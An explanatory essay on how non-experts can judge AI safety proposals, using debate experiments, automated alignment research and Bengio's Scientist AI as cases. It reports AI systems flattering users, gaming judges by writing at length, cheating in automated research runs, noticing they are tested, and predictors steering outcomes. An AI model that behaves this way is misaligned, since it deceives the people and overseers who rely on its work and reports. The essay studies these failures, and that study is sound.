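In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. The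 study can't show whether each extra claim persuades people a little or whether a long list just looks like a strong case.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, so the results may not apply to a committee that knows its witnesses.

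A committee can guard against clever speakers by asking for written answers and allowing a month for each. AI weakens this protection because either side can now use it to produce a fluent submission with 400 factual claims, more than the committee could check. Limiting each side to twelve claims, each with a source, might restore some of the balance, because the committee could then have someone check them all.

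### Breakthroughs that only the chatbot believed in

From 2025 onward, newspapers and internet forums reported cases of chatbots convincing users that they had made a great discovery. Some users believed they had found new mathematics or physics, and others believed they had solved AI alignment. The chatbot had typically praised the idea, developed it in technical language, and helped write it up. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

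Such conversations can produce the sense of clarity that Nguyen describes, because the chatbot answers every question immediately and can connect the idea to almost anything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake being able to find something with a search engine or an AI system for knowing it, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier.

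Praise from a flatterer is almost no evidence that an idea is good. If a chatbot praises 95% of important ideas and 90% of unimportant ones, its praise multiplies the odds that an idea is important by less than 1.06. An idea that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being important before the conversation still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance afterwards.

Forum members who had seen many of these cases proposed checks:

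- Give the idea to a different model in a new conversation, without saying whose it is, and ask for the most serious faults.
- Explain the idea in one's own words, without the chatbot's help.
- Search for earlier work on the same question.
- State a prediction that could turn out false, and test it.
- Show a short version to someone who works in the field.

The first check is the easiest, but approval from a second chatbot adds little, since developers train their models on much the same writing. A chatbot told to find faults will also find some in a good idea, so the author has to see whether he can answer them. Testing a prediction is better, because the result doesn't depend on what the author hopes to hear. An idea isn't wrong just because a chatbot helped with it. But the designers of the hospital system may also have developed their safety argument with an AI system, and their job titles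 don't exempt them from these checks.

### What can be said for attraction

Distrusting every attractive idea would be a mistake. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). Several of these also make a vision appealing. When a simple theory explains many facts it could easily have failed to fit, its success would be a remarkable coincidence if the theory were badly wrong. A vision of an unbuilt system has had few such chances to fail, so its simplicity is weaker evidence that it is right.

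The feeling of insight may also be useful. *The Eureka Heuristic* (Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, 2018) proposes that it helps people choose the right solution to a problem. Nguyen cites work by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that trusting ideas that are easy to process works well when most of the statements a person meets are true. That condition may hold for a pharmacist reading reference books, but it is less likely to hold at a hearing where both sides have hired people to make their claims easy to accept.

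A vision can also be worth pursuing before anyone has good reason to believe it. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, determine the distances between the planets. He found the idea beautiful, but it was wrong. Wanting to confirm it helped lead him to Tycho Brahe's precise observations, and from those he worked out that the planets move in ellipses.

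A donor can therefore reasonably fund a design with a 5% chance of working if success would be valuable and failure would cost only money. Someone who funds research on Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without pursuing its own goals, doesn't need to believe it will succeed. The legislator is deciding whether to let a company run a system in hospitals, where failure could kill people, so she needs much stronger evidence.

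### Separating attraction from evidence

Before voting, she could close the designers' folder and write down each step between a hospital running low on insulin and a delivery arriving, and what would stop a bad order at that step. Like the people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, she would probably find gaps in her explanation. The gaps would give her questions to ask, though they would not show that the design is bad, since she is not a specialist. She could set the same task for a donor or board member who supports the design. If he can't do it, his enthusiasm doesn't come from understanding how the system works, though he may still have good reasons to trust the designers.

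She should also ask each side to name, in advance, a result that would count against its view. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration to scientists for a similar reason. A researcher who has publicly recorded a prediction can't easily reinterpret a failure as a success. The designers might agree that more than two unauthorised orders in 10,000 simulated shortages would refute their claim that the system shows restraint, and the critics might agree that none in 100,000 would make them less worried. If one side can't name such a result, its confidence doesn't come from evidence that tests could supply.

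She could check how much the presentation influenced her by having a colleague rewrite both submissions as plain lists of claims and evidence, without the grateful patients or the night without insulin. If a member who heard the designers speak gives the system an 80% chance of working, and similar members who read only the list give it 60% on average, the presentation may account for much of the difference. The list has to be complete for this to work, because a good speaker sometimes makes people notice evidence they would have skipped on the page.

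## Whether a safety proposal is easier to judge than to make

With a complete list of claims and evidence, the committee still has to decide whether the design is safe. Many people who work on AI safety hope that judging a design is much easier than inventing one. If so, people who could not build a safe system might still recognise one, and developers could let AI systems propose safety measures for people to assess.

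### Work that is easy to check

Most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Once somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how that person found it. A completed sudoku is just as easy to check. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but if mathematicians write it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program can check that every step follows from the earlier ones.

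The results of large projects are sometimes easier to judge than to produce. A reader of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, pointed out that the Apollo 11 mission was hard to engineer, but anybody could see the astronauts land on the Moon and come back. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for the mission without understanding rockets. Another reader noted that no single person could design an iPhone, yet Apple sells a phone that works.

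Wentworth thinks these successes are less typical than they look. He argues that when people successfully pay for intellectual work, they usually could have done each part themselves or are buying a fairly standard product. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and the app was a mess. A reader objected that people can tell software is slow and full of bugs without knowing how to write it. Wentworth agreed but said his uncle would have needed to know how to write software to pick out a competent developer.

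The reader's point helps the legislator detect ordinary faults. If the hospital system loses orders, pharmacists will notice within days. But a system that will cause a catastrophe in its third year may look exactly like a safe one for the first two, so she could not offer a prize for safety and wait to see who earned it.

### Ciphers nobody has broken yet

Security designs are difficult to check because they must withstand every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. In *Schneier's Law*, the security expert Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break. His failure to break it is not evidence that the cipher is unbreakable. Schneier thinks the only way to show that others can't break it either is to let the best cryptographers try for years.

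Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, made this mistake as a student in the early 1970s. He invented a scheme that he believed even government intelligence agencies could not crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

Testing that a product works does not show that it is secure. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier compares safety engineers, who protect a system against random faults, with security engineers, who must assume that an opponent will make the wrong thing fail at the wrong time. The hospital system needs both kinds of protection. Random testing may reveal how often it misreads a stock record, but an intruder would look for a situation the testers had missed. The system itself might do the same if it were capable enough and had learned a goal its designers did not intend.

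Schneier therefore asks what other systems a designer has broken before he looks at the design. The legislator can ask both sides the same question. A designer who has defeated several other companies' safeguards has shown a skill that an elegant plan doesn't demonstrate.

Even in cryptography, people can disagree about how hard it is to judge a design. In an online discussion of alignment proposals, one participant said that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one. Another replied that people had first needed decades of work to learn what a good cipher must withstand. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used standard, took about a tenth of that effort, and noted that nobody has yet proved AES secure.

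A plan for controlling AI over the next thirty years is harder to judge than a cipher. Someone who breaks a cipher can prove it by producing the secret message, but a critic of the plan can usually offer only another argument.

### Looking good and being good

Wentworth has also argued that almost all the possible alignment proposals that look good to an evaluator are bad. Of all the ten-page documents that anyone could write, some would look to the evaluator like good proposals. Far fewer would also be good, because they must satisfy a further, complicated condition, and in so large a space of documents each condition of that kind cuts the number enormously.

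Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is sound, and an evaluator accepts every sound proposal and only 1 in 1,000 of the unsound ones. Out of 10 million proposals, she would accept all 1,000 sound ones and about 10,000 unsound ones. Only about 9% of the proposals she accepted would be sound.

| Share of unsound proposals she accepts | Chance that an accepted proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
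| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A reviewer can reasonably reject some good proposals in order to accept fewer bad ones. If 1 in 10,000 proposals were sound, and stricter standards made her reject half of the sound ones but accept only 1 in 100,000 of the unsound ones, about 83% of the proposals she accepted would be sound.

The result depends just as much on where the proposals come from. If competent people had written them and 1 in 10 was sound, about 99% of the proposals approved by the evaluator who let through 1 in 1,000 of the unsound ones would be sound. One participant in the discussion objected to the counting argument on roughly these grounds. He said the argument seems to apply to human researchers too, which would imply that nearly everything convincing they write about alignment is wrong. He thought this was partly true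 at best, because people don't pick documents at random from everything that would convince a reader, and someone trying to find the truth will produce sound work far more often than chance would.

Others answered that evaluators rely more than they realise on a proposal's mistakes being honest ones. Human researchers seldom select their mistakes for their power to convince, but an AI system trained to win approval may do so. If such a system wrote 1,000 unsound proposals, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one passed. If it could also predict the evaluator's verdicts, it would need to submit only a proposal that would pass.

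Another reply to Wentworth is that when an evaluation is short, fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work. But if it is long, and critics who know as much as the author keep pointing out holes, good work may soon become the easier way to pass. Suppose each critic catches 90% of the unsound proposals that have got through so far. One critic would raise the share of passing proposals that are sound from the table's 9% to 50%, and a second would raise it to 91%. The second critic adds much less if the two share a blind spot.

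### Two advocates and one judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a way to provide such critics even when the author knows far more than any human. Developers train two equally capable AI systems to win arguments for opposite answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI system judges who wins. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, because an honest opponent can show the judge the flaw in the lie.

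*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) illustrates this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has heard only a few of the possible arguments, but Alaska's advocate would presumably have used a better one if it had one. This inference fails if the advocates are bad at predicting which arguments will win.

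A debate about the hospital system could narrow similarly. The designers' advocate claims that no hospital will run out of insulin, because the system always knows how much each one has. The critics' advocate replies that one rural hospital updates its records only once a week, which the designers' advocate denies. The legislator can telephone the hospital to check, even though she can't assess the software.

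The result of a debate also depends on the judge. A judge who will change her mind when someone exposes her bias could reach conclusions she would never have reached alone. But if she enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, she would reward the advocate who confirms them, and training would make the advocates better at it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate might therefore help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it.

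### What happened when people tried it

The best-known early success used judges who lacked information the advocates had. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one to questions about science-fiction stories they had not seen. Two copies of an AI model that could read the story each argued for one answer over three rounds, writing at most 150 words per round. Software marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

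| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by having a model pick the most convincing of several drafts, and the AI judges became more accurate. The same method made the judges less accurate when it was applied to the single adviser, who had no opponent to reply.

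The verified quotations helped a great deal, but the legislator has nothing like them, because nobody can settle a dispute about an unbuilt system by quoting a passage from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a later test with weak judges, on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, found that debate had smaller advantages over a single adviser.

Debate can also protect people from being talked out of a correct answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate or a single AI adviser. Judges who already held mainstream scientific views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

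In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 participants judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. The AI debaters' advantage over the participants was greater capability, not access to hidden text. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a session with a single adviser left it roughly unchanged at 49%.

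The judges improved, but they ended up only slightly more accurate than chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Combining several judges' answers by majority vote gave 62.5% accuracy, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question with one another after the debate did not make them more accurate. Judges who rated their certainty at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of the judgments were that confident. A legislator deciding whether to approve a system for every hospital in the country would want more reliable judgments than these.

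Carro and colleagues found that debate did not generally help AI models judge more accurately. It improved one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but reduced that of a much smaller one from 72% to 48%. They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer (about 17% of the time) than a wrong one (9%). When the panel contained different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%).

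Developers would mainly use debate to train AI systems, and a system in training has many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only signal of whether its answers were right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic attacking each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

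The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. They think that training with debate will probably lead players to game the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. They could see the problem because they had the right answers to compare with the judge's verdicts, which nobody has for a safety claim about an unbuilt system.

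### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate has a theoretical weakness too. A dishonest advocate can break an easy question into a hundred smaller claims, one of which is false, in a way that makes the false one infeasible to find. The honest advocate may know that the argument must contain a flaw but be unable to point to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in an early experiment.

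*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover supplies the smaller claims, and an estimator only has to give each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gives each of a hundred claims a probability of 99%. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any one of these figures is wrong. But if the argument needs every claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

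Under these rules, the estimator can on average defeat a false argument without much more computing power than the prover. However, some true arguments also lose. An argument that depends delicately on a hundred uncertain steps looks the same whether one step is false or none is, so the judge must reject it in both cases. Only a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly, is guaranteed to win. An engineer might make an argument more stable by adding overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

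These guarantees assume, among other things, that the human judge answers the simplest questions correctly. Specialists in how to check arguments also released an earlier draft of the proof that defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of them later found and fixed it.

### What a formal proof leaves open

A computer can check a proof more thoroughly than any human judge can. If the program is working properly, a successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions someone typed in, but not that those were the right ones.

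A reader in the Lean community (2022) noticed something odd about a problem that an OpenAI system had solved. The formal version contained a typo that gave one function a formula intended for another. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI confirmed that the error had made the problem much easier. The proof was valid, but it solved a different problem from the one intended. Polu explained that student contractors had translated the problems into formal language and that people make mistakes.

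More recent results show the difference between checking a proof and checking what people say about it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also turned each argument into a proof that Lean can check. Experts who then read the nearly 250-page paper complained that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without citing them properly, Scientific American reported. OpenAI had claimed that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't check who thought of the idea. When OpenAI submitted proofs to a research-level challenge in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

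Suppose the hospital system's designers prove that its software will never let a hospital's recorded stock of insulin fall below three days' supply. A computer could check the proof, and the legislator could reasonably trust the result. But the proof would not show whether the records match what is on the shelves, or whether three days is long enough when a road is flooded. A proof can still make her task easier by moving the dispute to assumptions that she, as a former pharmacist, can judge.

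It is much harder to state formally that a system will not pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Someone would have to define mathematically what counts as such a goal and how it would appear in a very large number of parameters. Even a perfect proof would miss any dangerous case that the definition left out.

### Letting AI systems do the research

Some AI developers hope to give much of the alignment work to AI systems, which are faster and cheaper than people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this could succeed, but that success depends heavily on the kind of research people are trying to judge.

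Carlsmith calls research empirical when experiments can show whether it is right. If a researcher claims that a new training method makes a model less likely to lie, others can train a model that way and measure how often it lies. Conceptual research includes inventing control strategies that nobody can test yet and identifying new ways a system could become dangerous. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy and political debate, where disagreements often last for centuries. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing empirical work over to AI and less so about conceptual work. He hopes automated empirical research could first produce better ways to check conceptual research.

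The empirical part can go well, as a study from August 2026 shows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to work on ten known faults, such as lying under pressure and flattering users. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and saw its score. For every fault, the best-scoring method also reduced the problem on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

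The agents also outperformed 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that AI systems find.

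The researchers caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, building training data to imitate the test, or hiding a step that broke the rules. They excluded these runs, but they can't know how much cheating they missed. Another copy of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to approve the agents' code, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

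Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, and they warn that harder problems differ. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgment would miss their errors. The safety of the hospital system is partly a problem of this kind. AI agents might well reduce unauthorised orders in simulations. Whether the simulations resemble a real shortage, and whether the tests together justify running the system, are largely conceptual questions in Carlsmith's sense.

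### Whether to trust an AI evaluator

AI systems could help answer those questions too, but then people would have to decide how far to trust the answers. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because she knows how physicists are trained and how they review one another's work. When people assess a colleague's research, they usually have good evidence that he is trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI system is trying to, so they need to examine its work more closely, which is hardest for conceptual work.

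The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that trust between scientists rests on accountability, because colleagues can challenge a researcher's judgments and hold her responsible for them. On her view, nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so people can't trust it in this sense and can only rely on it as far as the evidence shows it is reliable. One answer is that trust doesn't need moral responsibility, and that predictable behavior in unusual cases would be enough if people could also find and correct the system's errors. Even then, somebody has to show that a particular system meets this standard before giving it the job.

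Relying on an AI evaluator can also be circular. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a dangerous fault as well as test for it. To check that it decides well, people need some idea of the right answer, which is what they wanted the evaluator to provide. They can start with cases where they already know the answer, but the evaluator may perform worse on the others.

The committee could get some evidence by planting mistakes, as it might when testing a security specialist. It could mix 3,000 proposals with known flaws into the pile and count how many the evaluator accepted. If the evaluator accepted three, its false-acceptance rate for flaws of that kind would be about 1 in 1,000, the rate that gave the 9% figure in the earlier example. The test would not cover flaws that nobody knows how to plant. It would also mislead the committee if the evaluator could tell the planted proposals from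 the real ones, which is a practical worry. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Apollo thought it could learn little either way without substantial further experiments, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

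## A worked case: Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Suppose the designers of the hospital system answer their critics by adding a guardrail, a second AI system that estimates the chance that each order will lead to serious harm and blocks the order before it goes out if that chance is too high. They want to use Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed in February 2025, as the guardrail. The proposal has published papers, critics and a famous inventor, so the legislator can try her tests on a real case.

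### A system that predicts and does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst dangers come from agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals. On their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the things it is able to do). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues propose building a system that has intelligence but no goals, and whose only action is to give probabilities.

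Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. For example, it might estimate a 4% probability that an order will leave a rural hospital short of insulin, by averaging over several theories of how the hospital uses insulin.

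The system would learn from human writing without imitating it. If an article claims that a drug is harmless, the training data would record only that the article claims this. The system would treat the article as one piece of evidence about whether the drug is harmless.

As a guardrail, the system would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that chance is above a set limit. Bengio and his co-authors also want it to help scientists choose experiments and find out whether anyone can build a safe agent more intelligent than people.

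### What LawZero has added

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the design. It started with $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026. The Be Giant article also reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

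The 2025 paper contains no equations. The mathematical argument came in the summer of 2026, from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, using it would raise the risk of a stated harm by more than a stated limit, compared with never releasing any of its answers. They then sort all possible predictors into groups with about the same training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then:

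P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The legislator can follow this proof. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. But if training can make them a billion times more common, the upper limit rises to 100%, and the proof no longer rules anything out. Bengio and colleagues argue that these two quantities, C and R, are small, but they have not measured them and acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice.

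They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm its users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the share could be as high as 1%, for example if a single blind spot about flattery caused all 10,000 mistakes.

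LawZero has also done experiments, and it describes one in which language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This ability may affect whether a model can notice that it is in training. But the researchers used existing language models, so the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

### Which statements an outsider can check

| Statement | Who can check it |
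|---|---|
| LawZero will show working products in 2027 | Anyone, in 2027 |
| The safety argument leaves out misuse and honest mistakes | Anyone who reads the paper's account of its scope |
| Events that the system gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time | Anyone, once it has answered enough questions with known outcomes |
| The limit C × R follows from the assumptions | Specialists, and a patient outsider |
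| The training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers | Specialists with access to the training code |
| More computing power brings its answers closer to the right probabilities | Specialists |
| Dangerous predictors are rare | Nobody yet, though specialists could refute it by finding many |

The last statement matters most to the safety argument and is the hardest to check. The third offers outsiders the best future test, but a predictor could be well calibrated on thousands of ordinary orders and still be wrong about the few that would kill people.

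### What the safety claim assumes

With its harm and conditions named, the safety claim might be that a Scientist AI predictor, used to check the hospital system's orders, will not pursue a hidden goal that leads to a shortage killing more than 100 people in its first year. The 2026 paper's argument supports this claim only if six things are true:

1. Developers never reward or select a predictor for the real-world effects of its answers.
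2. Nobody has rigged the training data or the starting assumptions.
3. Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar training scores.
4. Training does not make them much more common.
5. A predictor that reasoned perfectly from the data would be safe behind the guardrail, over a whole year of orders as well as for each order.
6. Withholding an answer is the safe choice.

The legislator can assess the sixth without knowing any computer science. If a guardrail does not approve a delivery of insulin, the patients it is meant to protect may die. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. She could help with that analysis by listing the drugs a hospital cannot do without for even a day.

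The fifth depends on whether the data contain enough information about how shortages happen. *AI and World Models* (January 2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design systems and prove them safe, with ordinary software checking the proofs. As the paper notes, any such proof similarly depends on a model of the world.

Engineers would also have to build the predictor. The 2026 paper sets out what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished procedure for it.

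Even if all six assumptions hold, the argument covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, interactions between several predictors, or agents that developers build on top of a predictor.

### Whether a predictor can turn into an agent

The 2025 paper says that a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a system that only classifies things need not have one. Raymond D, a commenter on LessWrong, objects that one could easily train a system that only classifies chess moves by quality. Always playing the move it rates highest would then produce a chess-playing agent without changing anything inside the system.

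Another LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, gives a more worrying example. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the system answers with a series of steps, including building an agent to do the work. The system would have given this answer without having any goal of its own, and the answer could even be correct.

The main reply from Bengio and his co-authors concerns training. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for what happens after it acts. Bengio and his co-authors would train Scientist AI only to explain a fixed body of data, so nothing in its training would favour answers that change the world. The system would also start afresh with each question, with no memory in which to keep a plan. The 2025 paper adds that theories containing a hidden agenda take longer to describe, and that ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data are considered.

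This is a reasonable reply to the fear that training will produce a goal nobody intended. It is a weaker reply to Raymond D, because in the chess example the goal comes from the person using the system. The guardrail could refuse to release a dangerous plan for curing cancer, but only if it detected the danger, and the theorem does not cover cases where it misses the danger by mistake.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose hospitals will hoard insulin and cause a shortage if the system forecasts one, but there will be no shortage if it forecasts none. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives. The 2025 paper raises the concern that a system could use this freedom to influence events. In the 2026 design, separate code chooses the forecast by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

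Bengio and colleagues also show that their conditions do not rule out every kind of steering. In one example, a number moves up or down partly in response to the predictions. The symmetry they require would stop a predictor from steering the number towards 5 from both sides, but not from steering it towards 0. They concede that a predictor could have knowledge that nobody can get it to express. They think a hidden goal would still be detectable, either in the system's explanations or in a pattern of errors that training would penalise.

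### Whether users will turn it into one

The 2025 paper explains how a user could use Scientist AI as an agent. The user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and report what happened. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers. They also say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

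A second copy would probably share the first one's blind spots. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to combine safeguards, treats Scientist AI as one component and recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of it. No guardrail will help if a thief copies the predictor and runs it without the guardrail. The legislator can address this by requiring the company to guard the system and report thefts.

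### Whether agents will win in the market

The podcast host Robert Wiblin raised the objection to Bengio that companies want agents that do things. Bengio admitted he could have explained himself better, since he had talked mostly about predictors without goals. He answered that in the short term such a predictor could improve the guardrails that companies already put around their agents.

Using the predictor as a guardrail gives it a purpose even if agents become the dominant kind of AI, but it makes the project more expensive. According to TRT World, Bengio told an interviewer that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need a system comparable to the best commercial ones, on a starting budget of $30 or $40 million. It plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.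 In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. The donation will help with the cost, but it is very weak evidence about safety, since NVIDIA could have made the same donation to a design that will fail.

### Who the critics are

An outsider who counts the objections will overestimate how many people reached them independently. Raymond D's comment and the post about curing cancer appeared on the same forum, and the post refers to blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years earlier. Wiblin asked his questions as an interviewer, so they do not show that he thinks the design will fail. The 2025 paper also raises all three objections and cites work from 2012 on the dangers of question-answering AI, so the worry that a predictor might behave like an agent is older than Scientist AI.

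This does not weaken the objections as arguments, since anyone can examine the chess example, no matter who thought of it. But the legislator should not treat two forum posts and an interview as three independent expert opinions against the design.

The supporters overlap more. Six of the 2026 paper's sixteen authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so the second paper develops the first and does not independently confirm it. It acknowledges LawZero and several outside funders, including the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI safety. LawZero's team page lists the founder and chief executive of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. If the legislator's committee wanted an outside assessment from METR, it should first ask what that connection involves.

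The paper's admissions deserve more weight than its praise. Its authors had every reason to present C and R as known to be small, but they wrote that nobody can compute them directly. That is good evidence that they are trying to describe the argument accurately, though the argument could still be wrong.

### Two other ideas from scientists of equal standing

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The three have conflicting ideas about how to make advanced AI safe.

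LeCun calls his proposed design objective-driven AI. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he described a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and then chooses the actions that best meet its objectives. Engineers would build some of the objectives in permanently. In LeCun's later descriptions, these include guardrails that every plan must satisfy, such as not hurting anyone nearby. He expects engineers to improve the guardrails gradually, as they did jet engine safety.

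A guardrail requires someone to write down what counts as harm. A system that searches through millions of plans may find one that satisfies the guardrail's wording but not its purpose, as people find loopholes in laws. Bengio and colleagues make this objection to goal-seeking systems in general. It also applies partly to their own guardrail, although they hope to reduce the problem by having the system consider many interpretations of a rule.

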